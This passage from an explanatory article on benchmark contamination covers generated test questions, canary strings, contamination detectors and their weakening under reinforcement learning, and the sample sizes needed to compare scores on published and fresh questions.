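But the program describes all 28 trillion problems with the same few sentence patterns, and a model can learn those patterns from far fewer examples. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on DyVal's output, and the model improved on new DyVal questions, including ones harder than those it was trained on. It also improved on six existing tests, including GSM8K, so it had learned more than DyVal's wording. The researchers suggest that those tests may contain problems similar to DyVal's.

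A program's rigid answer format can also distort scores. Four models scored 0% on all seven tasks, and the researchers suspected that contamination or poor training data explained three of these models' good results elsewhere. But two of the tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50% on those. The models more likely failed to put their answers inside the required brackets.

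To limit such practice, White and colleagues publish all of LiveBench's code except the code that generates its questions, which they change whenever they make new questions.

Language models can write more varied questions than a fixed template can produce. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters and Claude Opus 4.6 check them. Gemini first built a chain of solution steps, then wrote a question that required it. Experts found errors in 3% of a random sample of the machine-learning questions and no errors in the finance samples. If the questions leak, the researchers can generate more, but checking them is slow. The experts spent 118 hours checking questions, about 24 minutes on each.

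Gemini and Claude were also among the 12 models that took the test. This could favour them, because a question with a wrong answer is most likely to stay in the test if both models make the same mistake.

### Holding out templates and rules

Test makers can publish part of the program that generates their questions and keep the rest secret. For addition in unusual number bases, they could publish the part that writes base-9 sums in a few standard wordings, then test models on three kinds of new question.

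| New question | What success adds |
|---|---|
| New base-9 sums in the published wording | The model has not just memorized the answers |
| Base-9 sums in a secret template, such as a story about a shop | The skill does not depend on the published wording |
| Sums under a secret rule, such as a shuffled order of digits | The skill goes beyond base 9 |

A model that scored 95%, 90% and 50% on these would have learned base 9 well but have trouble with unfamiliar number systems. That conclusion depends on the three kinds being equally hard for someone who has practised none of them, which the test makers would need to check with people or older models.

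Holding out whole rules is the best protection here against a targeted fix, because a developer who knows only about the base-9 failure cannot train directly on the held-out rules. The protection is incomplete because the developer can still train on many other invented rules.

### Marker strings

Marker strings, also called canary strings, rely on developers' cooperation. In 2022, the makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, added a unique string of hexadecimal digits to their files so that developers could remove any document containing it. Other test makers included the same string in their own markers, so a filter for BIG-bench would also remove their tests.

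The string does not protect a question that someone copies without it, and developers do not always filter for it. According to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have all reproduced the string. Nobody could guess such a string, so each model must have trained on at least one document that contained it. That document may not have been a test, because people also put the string in blog posts about testing.

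Google has chosen not to filter by marker. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says the company instead looks for the text of test questions, which also catches unmarked copies. The post's author thinks this method is weaker because it misses tests that Google has not thought to exclude. Each method catches documents that the other misses, so developers could use both, as the commenter would prefer.

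### Questions that a model can answer but not learn

Al-Lawati and colleagues assume that published tests will end up in training data, so they propose publishing them in a form useless for training. When a transformer reads a question, it computes sets of numbers for each token, called the key-value cache. To write an answer, it needs only this cache and one more set of numbers from near the end of the network. Ordinary training needs the words themselves. Test makers would therefore publish these numbers and the correct answers, but not the questions.

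The proposal has three conditions. Recovering the question from the numbers must be impractical, a model must answer from them much as it would from the text, and researchers must be able to translate them for other models, because each model represents text differently.

None of these is certain yet. Other researchers have recovered text from key-value caches, but their attack works much worse on a design that many newer models use. For translation, Al-Lawati and colleagues rely on experiments that connected parts of different networks, and they call for further testing. The format also does not suit long conversations or games, where each question depends on earlier answers.

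There may be a simpler way to recover the questions. If a model can answer a question from the cache, a developer can probably also get it to repeat the question, and could then train on the output. Translation would cause another problem for studies of gap closure, because a translation error could look like a failure of the model.

### Looking for signs of exposure

Researchers can also look for signs in a model's behaviour that it has seen a test. One method, which exposed Qwen2.5, is to give a model half a question and ask it to complete the rest. Reddy M and Karmakar instead hid one wrong option in each of 513 MMLU questions and asked six models to restore it. In a second task, they removed a word from the question. They flagged a question if a model restored at least half of the option's wording or the exact missing word. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions.

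That figure is a poor estimate of contamination. A capable model can often infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence, or the fourth option from the other three, without having seen the question before. Reddy M and Karmakar compared the results with random guessing, but the useful comparison is with results on questions that no model has seen.

Other detectors use the probabilities a model assigns to text, which tend to be higher for text it was trained on. Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen seen question above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

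Reinforcement learning makes these detectors less reliable. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on half the questions from six tests, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on other problems. The best of ten detectors' scores fell from 89% to 80%, and the score of a simple detector based on probability fell from 75% to 61%.

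Reinforcement learning made the contamination harder to detect, but the contaminated model kept much of its unfair advantage. It led a clean version by 8.8 points before reinforcement learning, and by 5.0 after both models had the same training on clean problems. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the concealment to clipping, which limits how far each update can move a token's probability. When they removed clipping, the simple detector lost 2 points instead of 14.

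Contamination was even harder to detect when it came at the end of training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on test questions with written reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet almost every detector performed close to chance. The models had also become more confident about unseen questions from the same tests, so their confidence differed little between seen and unseen questions.

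Researchers have since designed detectors for models trained with reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces Self-Critique, which looks for signs that a model has settled on a single line of reasoning for a question. It improved the average AUROC by up to 30% over earlier methods. But it scored 70%, 44% and 42% on three other models that Gwak, Kwak and colleagues tested in *LaRA* (2026). Their own detector, which measures how a model's internal activity changes when they remove key information from a question, scored 63%, 80% and 54%. This detector needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

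Gwak and colleagues had only 30 seen and 30 unseen questions per model, so a detector that guessed at random would score between 35% and 65% about 95% of the time. The unseen questions also all came from AIME 2026, while the seen ones came from the models' training sets, so a detector might be responding to a question's source instead of whether the model had seen it. One older method scored 26%, so far below chance that the two groups probably differed in some way besides whether the model had seen them.

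When current detectors find nothing, then, the model may still have trained on the test. Fresh items remain the better check.

### How many fresh questions a comparison needs

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% on published questions and 80% on equally hard fresh ones. The number of questions needed in each set to detect that difference is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

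Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. The required size is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 900 questions in each set.

| Accuracy on published questions | Accuracy on fresh questions | Questions needed in each set |
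|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | about 5,300 |
| 85% | 80% | about 900 |
| 85% | 75% | about 250 |
| 85% | 65% | about 70 |

Many fresh test sets are small. A year's AIME has 30 problems, and LiveBench's tasks had between 36 and 100 questions each. With 100 questions in each set, a real gap of 5 points would fail to reach statistical significance about 85% of the time.

"No significant difference" therefore does not mean that two scores are equal. If a model gets 85 of 100 published questions right and 80 of 100 fresh ones, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 15 points. That range includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a gap three times as large as the one observed.

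To show that a gap has closed, researchers should decide in advance the largest gap they would ignore, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. If that limit is 5 points and the model's true accuracy is 85% on both sets of questions, they need about 870 questions in each set for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger gap. A limit of 3 points requires about 2,400.

These numbers hold only if the questions are independent, and questions generated from a few templates are not. Suppose a set of 900 questions contains 50 versions of each of 18 templates, and a model's results on any two versions of the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The set is then only as informative as about 35 independent questions, which is 900 divided by 1 + 49 × 0.5.

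Researchers need fewer questions if they can compare results in pairs, for example by giving an older and a newer model the same fresh questions. Suppose the newer model alone solves 7% of them, the older one alone solves 2%, and the two agree on the rest. About 280 questions would be enough to detect the 5-point difference. Pairing also works for original questions and their rewritten versions, but not for two unrelated sets of questions.
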